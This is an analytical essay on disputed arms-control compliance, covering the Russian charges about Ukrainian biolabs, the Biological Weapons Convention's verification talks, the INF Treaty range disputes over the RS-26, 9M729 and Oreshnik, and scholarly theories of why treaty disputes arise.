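After invading Ukraine in February 2022, Russia made the much larger charge that the United States had financed military biological research in Ukrainian laboratories. Its evidence included a 2005 agreement between the Pentagon and Ukraine's health ministry, papers on research into diseases carried by birds and bats, records of samples sent abroad, and an order to destroy germ collections as the invasion began. Russia also cited an American patent for releasing insects from a drone, and a Ukrainian company's enquiry about fitting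 spraying equipment to Turkish drones.

The United States confirmed that it had spent about $200 million since 2005 on 46 Ukrainian laboratories, clinics and diagnostic sites, but said the money was meant to prevent disease and secure dangerous germs. It also argued that granting a patent for a device did not mean the government had built or wanted it. Ukraine said its laboratories did ordinary public health and veterinary work. The World Health Organization said it had advised Ukraine to destroy dangerous samples so that fighting would not release them.

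Much of Russia's evidence therefore fit a harmless explanation that the accused governments had given openly. Animals carry many diseases that infect people, so health agencies study birds and bats, and a laboratory in a war zone has good reason to destroy its samples. Several Russian biologists examined the published lists of destroyed samples and said they were not evidence of weapons. The drone documents more strongly suggested a means of delivery, but Russia produced nothing to connect them with a germ, a laboratory or a military order.

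The timing suggests the charge was a pretext, since Russia needed to justify an invasion. But Russian officials had complained about American-funded laboratories near their borders for years before the war. Some may have believed the charge, though that would not make the evidence for it any stronger.

### Why the complaint ended without a finding

Under Article V, parties promise to consult one another about any problem in applying the convention. They later agreed that any party could call a formal meeting for this purpose. The only earlier meeting took place in 1997, after Cuba accused the United States of releasing crop-eating insects from an aircraft over the island. The United States said the pilot had released smoke to make the plane visible to a Cuban airliner. The governments involved could not reach a definite conclusion, partly because of the time that had passed since the flight.

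Russia called the second such meeting, held in Geneva on 26 August and from 5 to 9 September 2022. Russia presented its documents and a list of questions, and the United States and Ukraine replied at length. Most delegations that spoke doubted the charges or defended the laboratories, but the meeting could reach conclusions only by consensus. Russia rejected the accused governments' view that nothing remained to settle, and the final report recorded that the parties had not reached consensus.

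Article VI allows a party to take a complaint to the UN Security Council, which may investigate. On 24 October 2022 Russia became the first party to do so. It proposed a commission of all 15 Council members, including Russia and the United States, to investigate and report within about five weeks. On 2 November Russia and China voted for the proposal. The United States, Britain and France voted against it, and the other ten members abstained. A resolution needs nine votes in favour, so this one would have failed even without any vetoes.

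Neither procedure assigned an independent body to decide who was right. The convention has a small office to support meetings but no inspectors. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's senior disarmament official, told the Council that the UN knew of no biological weapons programme in Ukraine and had neither the mandate nor the capacity to investigate. The UN Secretary-General can send experts to investigate an alleged biological attack, but Russia's main charge concerned laboratories.

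Inspectors could have tested specific allegations by comparing laboratory records, equipment and samples with the health projects that Ukraine described, although they could not have ruled out a hidden site. They would also have needed access to a country at war and partly occupied by Russian forces. As with the modernised radars at Thule and Fylingdales, the two sides agreed on many of the facts, including that the laboratories existed, had Pentagon funding and held dangerous germs. They disagreed about the work's purpose, and the convention left that judgment to governments that had already taken sides.

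### American findings about Russia

The US State Department also found, in its 2025 report, that Russia "maintains an offensive biological warfare program" and violates both Article I and Article II, which requires parties to destroy their old weapons or turn them to peaceful use.

History supports this finding much more strongly than it supports Russia's charges. The Soviet Union helped write the convention and then secretly built a very large weapons programme. In 1979 more than 60 people died of anthrax in Sverdlovsk after a leak from a military laboratory. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, a cover story that persuaded some Western scientists. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the Soviet programme and ordered an end to it. Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to visit one another's sites, but the arrangement broke down in the mid-1990s over access to military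 laboratories.

The State Department's published evidence for the present programme mainly concerns concealment and capacity. Russia has not accounted for the old programme or shown that it dismantled it. In its annual declarations, Russia reports "nothing new to declare" about biodefence, and it has never disclosed testing at its military sites. In 2024 it was continuing an expensive renovation of a military institute at Sergiyev Posad, where Soviet scientists once worked on viruses for weapons.

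The renovation, the admitted violation and the closed sites together support serious suspicion. Renovation alone would show little, because a biodefence institute also needs modern laboratories. The public report describes no specific weapon or production run that would prove the finding, and it refers to further information at a higher classification. Outsiders therefore have to trust the American government's judgment, much as Russia asked them to trust its reading of the Ukrainian documents.

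The State Department is less certain about Iran. It says it has difficulty distinguishing some Iranian health research, drug production and biodefence from work the convention forbids. It believes Iran could use legitimate research to produce lethal agents if its leaders asked, but does not know whether they have ordered anyone to preserve that option. The concern is partly how close permitted work has brought Iran to a weapon, and Article I does not limit how close a state can get through such work. The department suggests that complete annual declarations from Iran might help.

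The United States did not discuss these findings with Russia in 2024. It could call its own meeting under Article V, but Russia could block any conclusion there and veto a Security Council investigation.

### Talks on verification, 2022–2026

In 2022 the parties put verification back on the agenda by creating a working group to strengthen the convention. They asked it to prepare recommendations on seven subjects for the next review conference, due in 2027. Like the earlier Ad Hoc Group, it decides by consensus.

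President Trump seemed to change the American position on 23 September 2025, when he told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Fluegel (2025), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, treated the announcement as an opportunity for new work on verification. The following month, the United States (2025) spoke more broadly to a General Assembly committee of modern tools for "enforcement, verification and implementation".

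The US government gave its fullest explanation at a lunchtime event in Geneva on 15 December. The main speaker was Thomas DiNanno, who two months later accused China of a secret nuclear test. CBW Events (2025) took the presence of such a senior official as a sign of political attention, but The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026) found his remarks unimpressive. DiNanno suggested that AI could help governments complete and analyse their annual declarations, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains and screen orders for synthetic DNA. He turned to verification in his last paragraph but did not mention AI there. The speakers avoided questions about how anyone would check that such an AI system worked, and the United States submitted no working paper.

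AI could still make existing information more useful. Governments submit declarations in different forms and languages, and software could compare them with scientific papers, purchases and earlier declarations far faster than a small staff could. It could detect, for example, that a country had published research from a laboratory it had never declared, but not why the country had omitted it.

False alarms would be another difficulty. Suppose a system examined 10,000 legitimate projects and 10 forbidden ones, caught 90 per cent of the forbidden projects, and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the legitimate ones. It would flag 9 forbidden projects and 100 legitimate ones, so only about one alarm in twelve would be correct. Someone would have to investigate all 109, and the convention still has no inspectors. Governments would also have to agree on whose system and data to use, and a hostile government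 could easily dismiss an unwelcome alarm as biased.

The working group has been negotiating over whether to hold further talks. Its draft report calls for the 2027 review conference to set up another group, open to every party, to develop measures for checking compliance. At the February 2026 session, the United States proposed limiting the new group to Articles I and II. Many others wanted a wider scope, and some wanted to include Article X, which promises access to biological equipment and knowledge for peaceful purposes. At the August session, delegates reached a compromise using the language of Article I and agreed on almost all the remaining points about what the new group might discuss.

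Governments had more trouble agreeing on the term "legally binding". Some hold that compliance can be verified only under binding rules, while others would add voluntary measures to a binding core. The United States questioned the term in August, which cast some doubt on how far Trump's announcement had changed its policy.

The Ukrainian dispute also affected the talks. Russia wanted the draft to mention its proposal that states declare their military laboratories overseas. Such a rule would be easier to apply than a test of intent, since a government can state who owns and pays for a building. It would burden the United States, which has foreign research partnerships, more than Russia, whose most suspect institutes are at home.

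Export controls divide the parties in a similar way. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports that some governments stress access to materials and technology for peaceful work, while others insist on their right to refuse sales that could contribute to weapons. A government that refuses to sell a fermenter judges the buyer's intentions for itself, and the buyer has little chance to appeal.

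By the end of August, delegates had agreed on 93.5 per cent of the draft, formally or informally, but no part was final until they accepted the whole. They had five working days left, from 7 to 11 December 2026. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who had presided over the 2022 review conference, warned that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding". Some delegates had begun to discuss moving part of the work to the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of biological weapons but not their possession.

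## Missiles tested near range limits, 1987–2026

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty on 8 December 1987. The treaty banned missiles by range, which avoided most of the arguments about intentions that governments have under the Biological Weapons Convention. Both countries agreed to give up all ground-launched ballistic and cruise missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, whatever their warheads or targets. Missiles on ships and aircraft remained legal. By 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846.

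The treaty ended in 2019 after a dispute over a Russian cruise missile. A less prominent dispute concerned a ballistic missile that Russia had tested once just beyond the treaty's upper range limit and then several times far below it.

### Classification by tested range

The INF Treaty listed by name the existing missiles it banned. For new types, Article VII set two rules for determining range (Reagan Library, 1987). A ballistic missile's range would be "the maximum range to which it has been tested". A cruise missile's range would be the greatest distance it could fly in its standard design mode before running out of fuel.

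The rules differ because the missiles fly differently. A ballistic missile burns its fuel in a few minutes and then coasts along a predictable curve, so both governments could measure the distance between launch and impact. A cruise missile flies like a small aircraft and can turn, change height or land with fuel left. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*, observers of a single flight would be unlikely to learn its maximum range, and would also need to estimate its fuel and weight. A cruise missile's capability therefore still had to be estimated, but the negotiators judged a ballistic missile's capability by its recorded tests, much as their successors relied on the speed and range of test targets in the 1997 statements on missile defence.

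Under the rule, a single flight beyond 500 kilometres brought every ballistic missile of that type under the ban. But a new ballistic missile was exempt if it had flown beyond 5,500 kilometres even once, because it then counted as an intercontinental missile, which other treaties limited. A government that wanted a missile for use against Europe or China therefore had a reason to test it once beyond 5,500 kilometres.

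In 1988, while American senators were considering whether to approve the treaty, they asked whether the Soviet Union could build a missile like the SS-20, a banned three-warhead weapon with a range of 4,000 kilometres, and exempt it with a single long flight. Maynard Glitman, the chief American negotiator, said that it could, because one test beyond 5,500 kilometres would be enough even if many shorter ones followed.

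The State Department later amended his answer in a letter to the Senate, saying that the missile might still fall under the ban if the long flight used a different configuration from the shorter ones, such as fewer warheads. The department did not say whether the Soviet Union agreed. The United States had a reading of the treaty that the Soviet Union had not accepted, as with the American definition of testing "in an ABM mode" in 1972.

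### How one missile can fly both distances

By the formula given earlier for an airless, non-rotating Earth, a missile needs a speed of about 6.1 kilometres a second to travel 5,500 kilometres and about 4.1 to travel 2,000. A heavier payload lowers the speed it can reach, because the engines have to accelerate the warheads as well as the casing. Each rocket stage adds a speed equal to its exhaust speed multiplied by the natural logarithm of the ratio of the missile's mass before the burn to its mass afterwards.

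The last stage of a hypothetical missile holds 7 tonnes of fuel in a 0.8-tonne casing and has an exhaust speed of 2.7 kilometres a second. With a payload of 0.8 tonnes, burning the fuel reduces the combined mass of stage and payload from 8.6 to 1.6 tonnes and adds 4.5 kilometres a second. With a payload of 1.2 tonnes, the mass falls from 9 to 2 tonnes and the gain is 4.1. If the lower stage has already supplied 1.8 kilometres a second in both cases (in practice, slightly less with the heavier payload), the final speeds are 6.3 and 5.9 kilometres a second, which correspond to ranges of roughly 6,200 and 5,000 kilometres. Another 400 kilograms of warheads would move this missile from one treaty category to the other.

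Engineers can also make a missile land short of its full range by stopping its engines early or by sending it higher or lower than the most efficient path. A missile fast enough to travel 5,700 kilometres could hit a target 2,000 kilometres away by climbing steeply to an altitude of about 2,600 kilometres, whereas the most efficient path to that target peaks at about 460. A path flatter than the most efficient one also reduces range, but gives a defender less time to react.

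Foreign radars can detect such differences in speed and height, and the radio signals a missile sends to its engineers may reveal more, but only distance counted under Article VII.

### The RS-26

Russia began testing the RS-26, also called Rubezh, in September 2011. Russian officials described it as a new intercontinental missile based on the heavier Yars. The table combines the flights listed by the Congressional Research Service, CSIS's *RS-26 Rubezh*, and Rehbein and Swegle's *Russia’s November 21 Missile Attack on Dnipro* (2025). Only Rehbein and Swegle list the December 2013 flight.

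| Date | Route | Distance | Reported payload |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2011 | Plesetsk towards Kamchatka | Failed within 10 km | Single warhead |
| May 2012 | Plesetsk to Kamchatka | 5,700–5,800 km | Single light warhead or dummy |
| October 2012 | Kapustin Yar to Sary Shagan | About 2,000 km | Single warhead, heavier by one account |
| June 2013 | Kapustin Yar to Sary Shagan | About 2,000 km | New payload, possibly several warheads |
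| December 2013 | Kapustin Yar to Sary Shagan | About 2,000 km | Several warheads |
| March 2015 | Kapustin Yar to Sary Shagan | About 2,000 km | Not specified |

The one long flight exceeded the limit by only about 5 per cent. After the June 2013 flight, an American news report quoted unnamed officials who believed that Russia had labelled an intermediate-range missile as intercontinental to escape the INF Treaty. Some critics called the missile a violation. Others, more carefully, accused Russia of circumvention, meaning that it had kept to the treaty's wording while defeating its purpose.

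The violation charge was weak. The Federation of American Scientists' *Russian Missile Test Creates Confusion and Opposition in Washington* pointed out in July 2013 that the missile had already flown 5,800 kilometres, which was enough under Article VII to put it outside the treaty's range limits. Dvorkin (2013), in *About the Complaints Made Regarding Russia’s Alleged Violations of Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces*, wrote that engineers had always tested intercontinental missiles over short distances as well as long ones. The analyst Pavel Podvig observed that most such missiles could hit targets much closer than 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet SS-19, for instance, had a minimum range of about 1,000 kilometres and a maximum of 11,000. Russia had also flown an older intercontinental missile, the SS-25, from Kapustin Yar to Sary Shagan without anyone calling it an intermediate-range weapon.

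The Federation of American Scientists added an American example, a Trident II missile that flew 2,200 kilometres in a test although its range was well over 7,400 kilometres. This comparison is less useful because Trident is launched from submarines, so the INF Treaty did not cover it at any range.

These examples show that a short flight does not make a missile intermediate-range, but they do not resolve the suspicion about the RS-26's payload. Nobody doubted that the SS-25 could cross an ocean with its normal warhead, whereas the RS-26 had only just passed 5,500 kilometres with a light one. Rehbein and Swegle argue that the RS-26 should have been judged by whether it could fly as far with the several warheads Russia meant it to carry. They expected the two governments to argue about this endlessly unless a future treaty dealt with payloads explicitly.

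There were innocent reasons to use the shorter route. Engineers could test whether the missile-defence radars at Sary Shagan could track the new warheads. Flights within Russia and Kazakhstan also kept the warheads away from the foreign ships that watched tests near Kamchatka. Both explanations are plausible, but the missile may still have been unable to carry the heavier load to Kamchatka.

If the long flight carried one light warhead and the later flights carried several, the RS-26 matched the case that the State Department had described to the Senate in 1988. The United States never publicly applied that interpretation to the RS-26, and the department's 2018 compliance report referred to "the RS-26 ICBM" (intercontinental ballistic missile). American officials may have concluded that the payloads were similar enough, or they may not have wanted to accuse Russia on the basis of an interpretation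 it had never accepted.

Defenders of the missile also said that Russia would have to count it under New START, the 2010 treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear forces. *Russia’s Rubezh Ballistic Missile Disappears off the Radar* (Golts, 2017) reports that Russian experts argued each RS-26 would use up part of an allowance Russia could have used for a missile able to reach the United States. This was a good answer to the fear that Russia would gain missiles outside any limit, but it was less convincing against the charge of circumvention, since Russia might have thought the exchange worthwhile. Russian officials planned to base the first RS-26s near Irkutsk, from where they could have reached China but not Europe.

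The loss to the INF Treaty would have been limited in any case, because the treaty never protected Europe from intercontinental missiles. Frank Carlucci, the American defence secretary, acknowledged in 1988 that the Soviet Union could aim its strategic missiles at Europe and that nothing in the treaty prevented it.

New START's coverage of the RS-26 also depended on what Russia later did with the missile. Golts relays Podvig's point that the treaty treated a new missile as a prototype until its owner deployed it or launched more than 20. A prototype had few fixed characteristics, so Russia could in principle have cancelled the RS-26 without ever settling its category. Russia planned to show the missile to American inspectors in November 2015, as New START required before deployment, but called off the exhibition. In 2018 it dropped the RS-26 from its weapons plan, reportedly because it could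 not afford both the missile and the Avangard hypersonic glider. Rehbein and Swegle mention another possible reason, that Russia wanted to avoid a confrontation over the INF Treaty.

### Two launchers for one cruise missile

The dispute that ended the INF Treaty concerned the 9M729, a ground-launched cruise missile. The treaty let a party test a naval or air-launched missile from land, at any range, if the launcher was fixed, used only for tests, and distinguishable from operational launchers.

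In November 2018 Daniel Coats, the US Director of National Intelligence, described how Russia had exploited this exception (*Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*). Russia first flew the 9M729 well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, which would have been legal for a naval missile. It then flew the same missile less than 500 kilometres from a mobile launcher, which would have been legal for a short-range ground missile. By combining the two kinds of test, Russia developed a missile that could fly a forbidden distance from a mobile launcher on land.

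This pattern explains why the United States took so long to make its accusation. Rose Gottemoeller, a senior State Department official, told Congress that American intelligence had seen the tests begin in 2008 but could not tell at first that the missile was for use on land. Russia denied that the 9M729 had ever flown 500 kilometres, and said it had flown less than 480 in a maximum-range test in September 2017. The American case depended on showing that both launchers had fired the same missile. The United States gave Russia the coordinates of the tests, but outsiders had little evidence of their own to judge by. Russia displayed the missile's canister to foreign officers and the press in January 2019, but the display could not show how far the missile flew.

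Russia made three countercharges. First, it said that American target missiles, which used old rocket motors and flew about 1,000 kilometres in missile-defence tests, were intermediate-range missiles. The United States replied that they had never carried warheads and that the treaty expressly allowed such boosters for research. Second, Russia said that armed drones met the treaty's definition of a cruise missile, an "unmanned, self-propelled vehicle" that flies by aerodynamic lift. The United States answered that a drone has a remote pilot and returns after releasing its weapons, whereas a missile destroys itself, but the treaty's definition did not mention whether the vehicle returns. Third, Russia objected to the Mk 41 launchers at an American missile-defence site in Romania, because warships use Mk 41 launchers to fire Tomahawk cruise missiles. American officials said the land version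 lacked the software and equipment to do so and had never fired a ground-launched cruise missile. This was a sound reading of the treaty, but Russia could not see the software from outside, and the treaty did not require the two versions to look different.

### After the treaty

The United States left the treaty on 2 August 2019. President Vladimir Putin then promised not to deploy missiles of the formerly banned ranges in any region until American ones arrived there. NATO governments dismissed the promise because Russia had already deployed the 9M729.

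Russia ended its moratorium on intermediate-range missiles on 4 August 2025. *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium* (Liang, 2025) lists the American weapons that Russia gave as its reasons. One was Typhon, which the US Army had used in exercises in the Philippines and Australia. Typhon fires Tomahawks from a variant of the Mk 41 launcher, which confirms Russia's argument that launchers of this family can fire them from land. It does not confirm that the launchers in Romania could have done so without modification.

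The United States designed the Precision Strike Missile for a maximum range of 499 kilometres, one kilometre below the range at which the INF Treaty's ban began. In October 2021 the American army flew it farther than that, which was legal because the treaty had ended. If the treaty had still been in force, its rules on launchers would have extended the ban to every HIMARS, the widely used truck that fired the missile.

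Russia used an intermediate-range missile in war before it ended its moratorium. On 21 November 2024 it fired the missile, Oreshnik, from Kapustin Yar at a factory in Dnipro, Ukraine. The missile released six warheads, each of which appeared to release six smaller projectiles. The Pentagon said the same day that the design was based on the RS-26, according to The War Zone's *Russia’s Experimental Ballistic Missile Used To Strike Ukraine*. Ukrainian intelligence instead attributed the missile to a newer programme, Kedr.

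CSIS's *Oreshnik* calls the missile a probable modification of the RS-26 and cites American estimates of its range from 3,500 to 5,470 kilometres. Its known flights have been much shorter. The attack on Dnipro covered about 800 kilometres in a reported 15 minutes. On an efficient path, a missile would cover that distance in six or seven minutes after its engines stop, so this one probably flew a high, steep path. A second attack, near Lviv in January 2026, covered about 1,450 kilometres.

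Russia stationed Oreshniks in Belarus in December 2025 and fired one at the Kyiv region on 24 May 2026. That was the third Oreshnik attack on Ukraine, and a member of the Russian parliament threatened a fourth in September (Mukhina (2026), in *Russia has fired its Oreshnik with six warheads at Ukraine three times*). It is unclear how many more Russia can build. Putin announced serial production in August 2025, but *Oreshnik Misses* (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026) reports that leaked letters from a Russian factory describe trouble calibrating Soviet-era guidance parts. It also reports that the Institute for the Study of War thought Russia might have only one working missile left in June 2026.

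### Does the Oreshnik vindicate the early suspicion?

The day after the attack on Dnipro, the arms control specialists Lewis and Stein (2024), in *The Oreshnik IRBM*, discussed the Oreshnik's relationship to the RS-26, which they called "treaty-skirting". The description seems fair, since critics had said that the RS-26 was an intermediate-range missile under another name, and a probable descendant of it was later openly intermediate-range.

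The physical evidence for the family link has since grown. In *The Missile That Came In from the Cold*, the open-source analyst luftlage reconstructed the Oreshnik's launcher from photographs, a patent and a scale model in the office of Belarus's president. The vehicle is a six-axle type that analysts had already connected with the RS-26. Its canister is too short for the first two stages of a Yars, but would fit the second and third. Soviet engineers built a missile called Skorost the same way in the 1980s, using the upper stages of another intercontinental missile, and abandoned it after the INF Treaty. The reconstruction could be wrong, since it relies partly on a scale model, but the support vehicles at an Oreshnik site in Belarus also suggest a connection with Yars because they are identical to those that Yars units use.

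RBC-Ukraine's *Wreckage analysis reveals Russia's new Oreshnik missile uses 2017 technology* (2026), relaying a Reuters investigation, adds that the missile fired in January 2026 bore a 2017 assembly date and contained parts from 2016 or earlier. The INF Treaty was in force in 2017, and Russia had not yet cancelled the RS-26. These dates make it more likely that Russia used leftover RS-26 hardware, but they do not prove that a complete Oreshnik existed in 2017. The debris luftlage examined came from the upper section, which holds the guidance system and releases the warheads, and engineers could have fitted an older section to a newer or altered missile.

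The RS-26 does not violate the treaty's text, because its 2012 flight exempted it under Article VII, whatever Russia built later. Under the State Department's stricter reading, its compliance would depend on the payloads it carried in flights between 2012 and 2015, which neither government has published.

The later weapon does support the view that the RS-26 was better suited to intermediate ranges. Podvig had explained why the RS-26 could legally count as intercontinental, and in November 2024 he wrote that it was "in effect an intermediate-range missile" and compared it to the SS-20, as The War Zone reported. These positions are consistent, because a missile can legally qualify as intercontinental by flying far enough in a test, even if it isn't very useful at that distance.

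The more closely the Oreshnik resembles the RS-26, the more it supports the critics. CSIS notes that some Western analysts think Russia made the Oreshnik by removing a stage from the RS-26. If so, the RS-26 had a longer range, and the Oreshnik's range is weaker evidence of what the RS-26 could do. But Rehbein and Swegle think the RS-26 probably had only two main stages, and luftlage reaches a similar view of the Oreshnik. If they are right, the Oreshnik may be much the same missile with a heavier load, as the critics suspected.

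It is harder to show that Russia intended from the start to deploy an intermediate-range missile under a false label. Russia shelved the RS-26 while the INF Treaty was still in force, and used its apparent successor only after the treaty had ended. A government with a suitable design in storage would probably have done the same whatever its earlier plans. However, luftlage cites a Russian military source who in 2005 named Skorost's technology as a basis for new missiles if Russia left the treaty. American intelligence also believed that Russia kept testing RS-26 equipment after 2018. This evidence suggests that Russia wanted to keep the option open, but does not show that it planned to deceive. The United States also kept a missile's range just inside the treaty limit and extended it after the treaty ended.

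Under the tested-range rule, the Oreshnik's legal status would have depended on whether it counted as a new type of missile or as an RS-26. A new type would have been banned, because the Oreshnik's longest known flight is about 1,450 kilometres, while an RS-26 would have been exempt because of its 2012 flight. A closer resemblance between the two missiles therefore strengthens both the critics' case that the RS-26 was an intermediate-range weapon and Russia's legal defence. Negotiators could remove this anomaly by classing a missile according to its longest flight with the payload it will carry in service, but each side would then have to let the other verify what its missiles carried.

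## Does ambiguity cause disputes or supply pretexts? Explanations since 1993

Governments settled some of the disputes over radars, tests, laboratories and missiles by agreeing on a definition or arranging a visit. Other disputes outlasted the treaty or helped to end it. Scholars disagree about whether unclear treaties and evidence cause disputes or give governments an excuse for disputes they would have had anyway.

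### Unclear wording and limited capacity

Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, argued that governments seldom set out to break a treaty. Governments need not sign treaties that do not suit them, and officials then comply by routine because reconsidering every obligation would take too much time. Chayes and Chayes admitted that their view was an assumption, since nobody can count how often states comply. For example, Iraq invaded Iran and Kuwait but respected its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia, and there is no obvious way to score that record.

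If most breaches are not deliberate, they may result from unclear wording, a lack of money or skill, or the time that large changes take, as Chayes and Chayes suggested. Four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, only about half the parties had fully met its reporting rules, and most of the others were developing countries that needed technical help. Capacity matters less in arms control, since any state can refrain from testing a bomb in the atmosphere. Wording matters more, because negotiators cannot foresee every case and sometimes cover a disagreement with a phrase that each side can read in its own way.

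Longer treaties still have this problem. The 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere was two or three pages long, while START, a later treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, was the size of a telephone book. But a detailed list suggests that anything missing from it is allowed, and the INF Treaty's precise rule on tested range left room for the RS-26.

Ambiguity can also arise when officials are trying to comply with a treaty. In the 1980s a legal unit in the Pentagon reviewed each planned test of Reagan's space-based missile defences. It approved devices that were too weak to work as parts of a real defence, and Chayes and Chayes thought it applied its rules conscientiously. But the rules were secret, and an outsider could not necessarily see the features that made a device weak. Chayes and Chayes doubted that the United States would have accepted Soviet tests on the same basis.

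Chayes and Chayes recommend that states keep asking for explanations, offer help where a state lacks the means to comply, and improve the procedures for settling disputes. Each step removes a possible excuse, so an honest state can correct its mistake and a deliberate violator eventually has none left. The Krasnoyarsk radar fits this account, and Chayes and Chayes considered it the subject of the only American charge against the Soviet Union that was not open to reasonable dispute. However, the United States also applied pressure by making progress on future agreements depend on the radar.

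### Do deep agreements need enforcement?

In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) called this view the "managerial" school and objected that it relied on a biased sample. They compared it to judging school orchestras by counting wrong notes. An orchestra that has lost most of its rehearsals may switch to easier music and make no more mistakes than before. Similarly, governments may comply with their treaties because they sign only undemanding ones.

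They called the missing factor "depth", meaning how far a treaty makes states depart from what they would have done without it. In a model of two countries with tariffs of 100 per cent, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits as the agreed cuts get larger. The threat of two periods of retaliation can deter cheating on a cut of 5 per cent. Even permanent retaliation cannot deter cheating on a cut of more than about 37 per cent, if each country values the next period at 95 per cent of the present one.

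Several Cold War agreements were shallow by this measure. The Interim Agreement of 1972 froze land-based missile launchers at roughly the existing number, and SALT II would have let nuclear weapons increase by 50 to 70 per cent. Good compliance with such limits is weak evidence of how governments would treat demanding ones.

The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s was more ambitious, and its parties broke it often. It did not define "naval base" or "fortification", so the parties could honestly disagree over Japan's Pacific islands. But unclear wording does not explain why the Japanese cruiser Atago was 20 per cent larger than Japan had announced.

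The INF Treaty and START are harder for the enforcement school to explain, because they required deep cuts without formal penalties. Downs and colleagues replied that estimates of the treaties' depth rest on the behaviour of a Soviet system that no longer existed. This is a better answer for START than for the INF Treaty, which was signed in 1987, four years before the Soviet Union broke up.

Both schools cite the rules on oil pollution from tankers. From 1954 governments limited how much oil a ship could discharge at sea, but could rarely catch a captain who exceeded the limit. In 1978 they instead required new tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water, and compliance rose to nearly 100 per cent. Chayes and Chayes attribute the rise to how easy the new requirement was to check. Downs and colleagues point out that ports could detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost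 its operator about $20,000 a day. These explanations support each other, because port officials could detain ships with confidence only once the rule concerned something they could see.

Enforcement is harder when the evidence is ambiguous. If a government punishes every suspicious act, it will sometimes punish a permitted one, but if it waits for proof, it may never act against a careful cheat.

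### Who decides when verification is "adequate"?

The political scientist Nancy Gallagher argues that what counts as "adequate" verification is a political choice. Scientists can estimate the chance of missing a violation, but they cannot say how large a chance is acceptable. Opponents of an agreement can therefore point to real uncertainty and set a standard that no monitoring system could meet.

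In 1977 the US Congress required arms control agreements to have "adequate verification". According to Chayes and Chayes, Carter administration officials took this to mean that the United States must be able to identify significant evasions in time to respond effectively. Someone still had to decide which evasions were significant and what response would be effective.

The argument over Soviet test yields supports Gallagher's view, because some senators used a real uncertainty to justify withholding consent to a treaty that would have supplied better data. So does what happened in 1987, when the Soviet Union accepted almost unlimited inspections and the United States backed away from its own long-standing demand for them.

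Politics can also lead a government to overlook a breach. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research organisation sceptical of arms control, argues that the US government "typically is loath to call out" violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process. The Reagan administration, however, listed many alleged Soviet violations. It still observed the ABM Treaty throughout the Krasnoyarsk dispute, so its accusations did not necessarily mean that it was looking for a pretext to withdraw.

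### Why an honest state may refuse inspectors

Another possible explanation for the American retreat on inspections in 1987 is that inspectors learn more than whether a state is complying. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that monitoring under an agreement must reveal enough to deter cheating but not so much that it gives the monitoring state a military advantage, and that these two requirements often conflict.

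In their model, one state may arm in secret while its rival watches. If the discount for future payoffs is small enough to ignore, an agreement without inspectors can hold when

[p + t(1 − p)] × S ≥ pG − k.

Here p is the chance that a secret programme succeeds in one period, and t is the chance that the rival detects a programme that has not yet succeeded. S is the joint benefit of avoiding an arms race, and therefore the most the rival can offer for compliance and later withdraw. G is how much better off the cheater is if it arms successfully than if it is punished, and k is the cost of the programme.

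Suppose p is 0.1, G is 12, k is 0.2 and S is 4, in arbitrary units. Cheating is worth 0.1 × 12 − 0.2, or 1. The expected penalty is 4 × (0.1 + 0.9t), which reaches 1 only if t, the chance of detecting an unfinished programme, is at least one in six. If satellites would detect such a programme only one time in ten, the agreement needs inspectors. But if the inspectors also learned how to defeat the other side's defences, their government might gain more by attacking than by keeping the agreement, in which case no level of inspection would both deter cheating and avoid giving a reason to attack.

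Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War is one of their main cases. They argue that Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it feared the United States would use the information to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it was hiding weapons. The inspections therefore never reassured other governments, which contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, Britain similarly feared that inspectors would expose its military weaknesses, while France would not trust limits on Germany without inspections.

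Coe and Vaynman use this trade-off to answer scholars, including Gallagher, who consider domestic politics the main obstacle to arms control. They argue that sceptics at home can block agreements because governments will not accept as much inspection as the sceptics want. This explains why the arguments recur, but not why the American government corrected its estimates of Soviet test yields by less than the evidence supported, since making better use of data it already had would not have exposed any American secret.

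### Which technologies are hardest to limit

The danger of exposing secrets depends partly on the technology, and Vaynman and Volpe tried to measure how. They studied 24 technologies, divided the histories of some into periods to get 29 episodes, and rated each episode high or low on distinguishability and integration.

To assess distinguishability, the researchers asked whether a technology's military and civilian versions looked different, came from different production processes and operated differently, and how quickly someone could convert one into the other. To assess integration, they asked how many uses the technology had and how cheaply people could adopt it. They then weighed the answers and chose an overall rating, so the method depends on judgment as well as measurement.

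| Uses easy to tell apart? | Widely integrated? | Episodes | Expected effect on agreements | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 2 | Few obstacles | Long-range missiles after 1970 |
| Yes | Yes | 16 | Inspections expose secrets, but states can often do without them | Aircraft, warships, air defences |
| No | No | 6 | Close inspections are necessary but expose little else | Nuclear and chemical technology |
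| No | Yes | 5 | Close inspections are necessary and expose too much | Drones, cyber weapons, biotechnology after 1953 |

The last combination is the "dead zone", where the only agreement they found was the Biological Weapons Convention.

Their most persuasive evidence comes from technologies whose ratings changed. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. Soviet space rockets and military missiles used the same boosters and launch sites, so the Americans wanted to inspect both, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s military missiles stood in hardened silos, while space rockets had grown larger and used well-known launch sites. The United States stopped demanding inspections, and the two governments agreed on limits.

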